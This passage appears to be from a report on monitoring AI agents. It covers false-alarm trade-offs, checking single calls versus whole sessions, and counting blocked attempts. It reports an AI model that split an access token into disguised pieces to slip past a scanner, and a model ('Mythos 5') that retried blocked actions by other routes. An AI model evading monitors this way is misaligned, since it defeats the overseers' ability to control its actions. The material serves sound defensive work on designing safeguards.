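| False alarms per clean call | Real cases caught, out of 29 | False alarms a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 | 600 | 52 hours |
| 0.01% | 15 | 60 | 6 hours |

If every alert paused the session, the more sensitive setting would interrupt up to 6% of the day's work. People who see mostly false alarms may also start to approve flagged actions without looking. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running agents deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic's products use classifiers to block hacking. These classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident Anthropic tested, but Anthropic doesn't use them for cybersecurity tests because they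 would block legitimate testing too.

Checking each call alone uses fewer resources than checking the whole session, but it can miss a plan spread over several steps. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the complete token. OpenAI's newer monitor checks the whole sequence of actions to catch this kind of workaround.

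Blocking also changes what the owner is measuring. If the monitor stops 15 of 29 stray writes, only 14 sessions will contain a completed one, but the agent is still trying as often as before. The owner should count blocked attempts separately, or an improvement in the safeguard will look like an improvement in the model's behavior. The agent may also keep trying after a block. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way after one of the company's product safeguards refused the first.

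Even a monitor that checks every call before it runs can react only after the agent has proposed something, and earlier steps may already have done damage. The monitor may also approve a command, such as running a build script, that does more than its text suggests. If the agent changes a settings file that the company can restore from a backup, a later alert may be enough. But to protect another team's repository from deletion, the company should remove the agent's permission to delete it.
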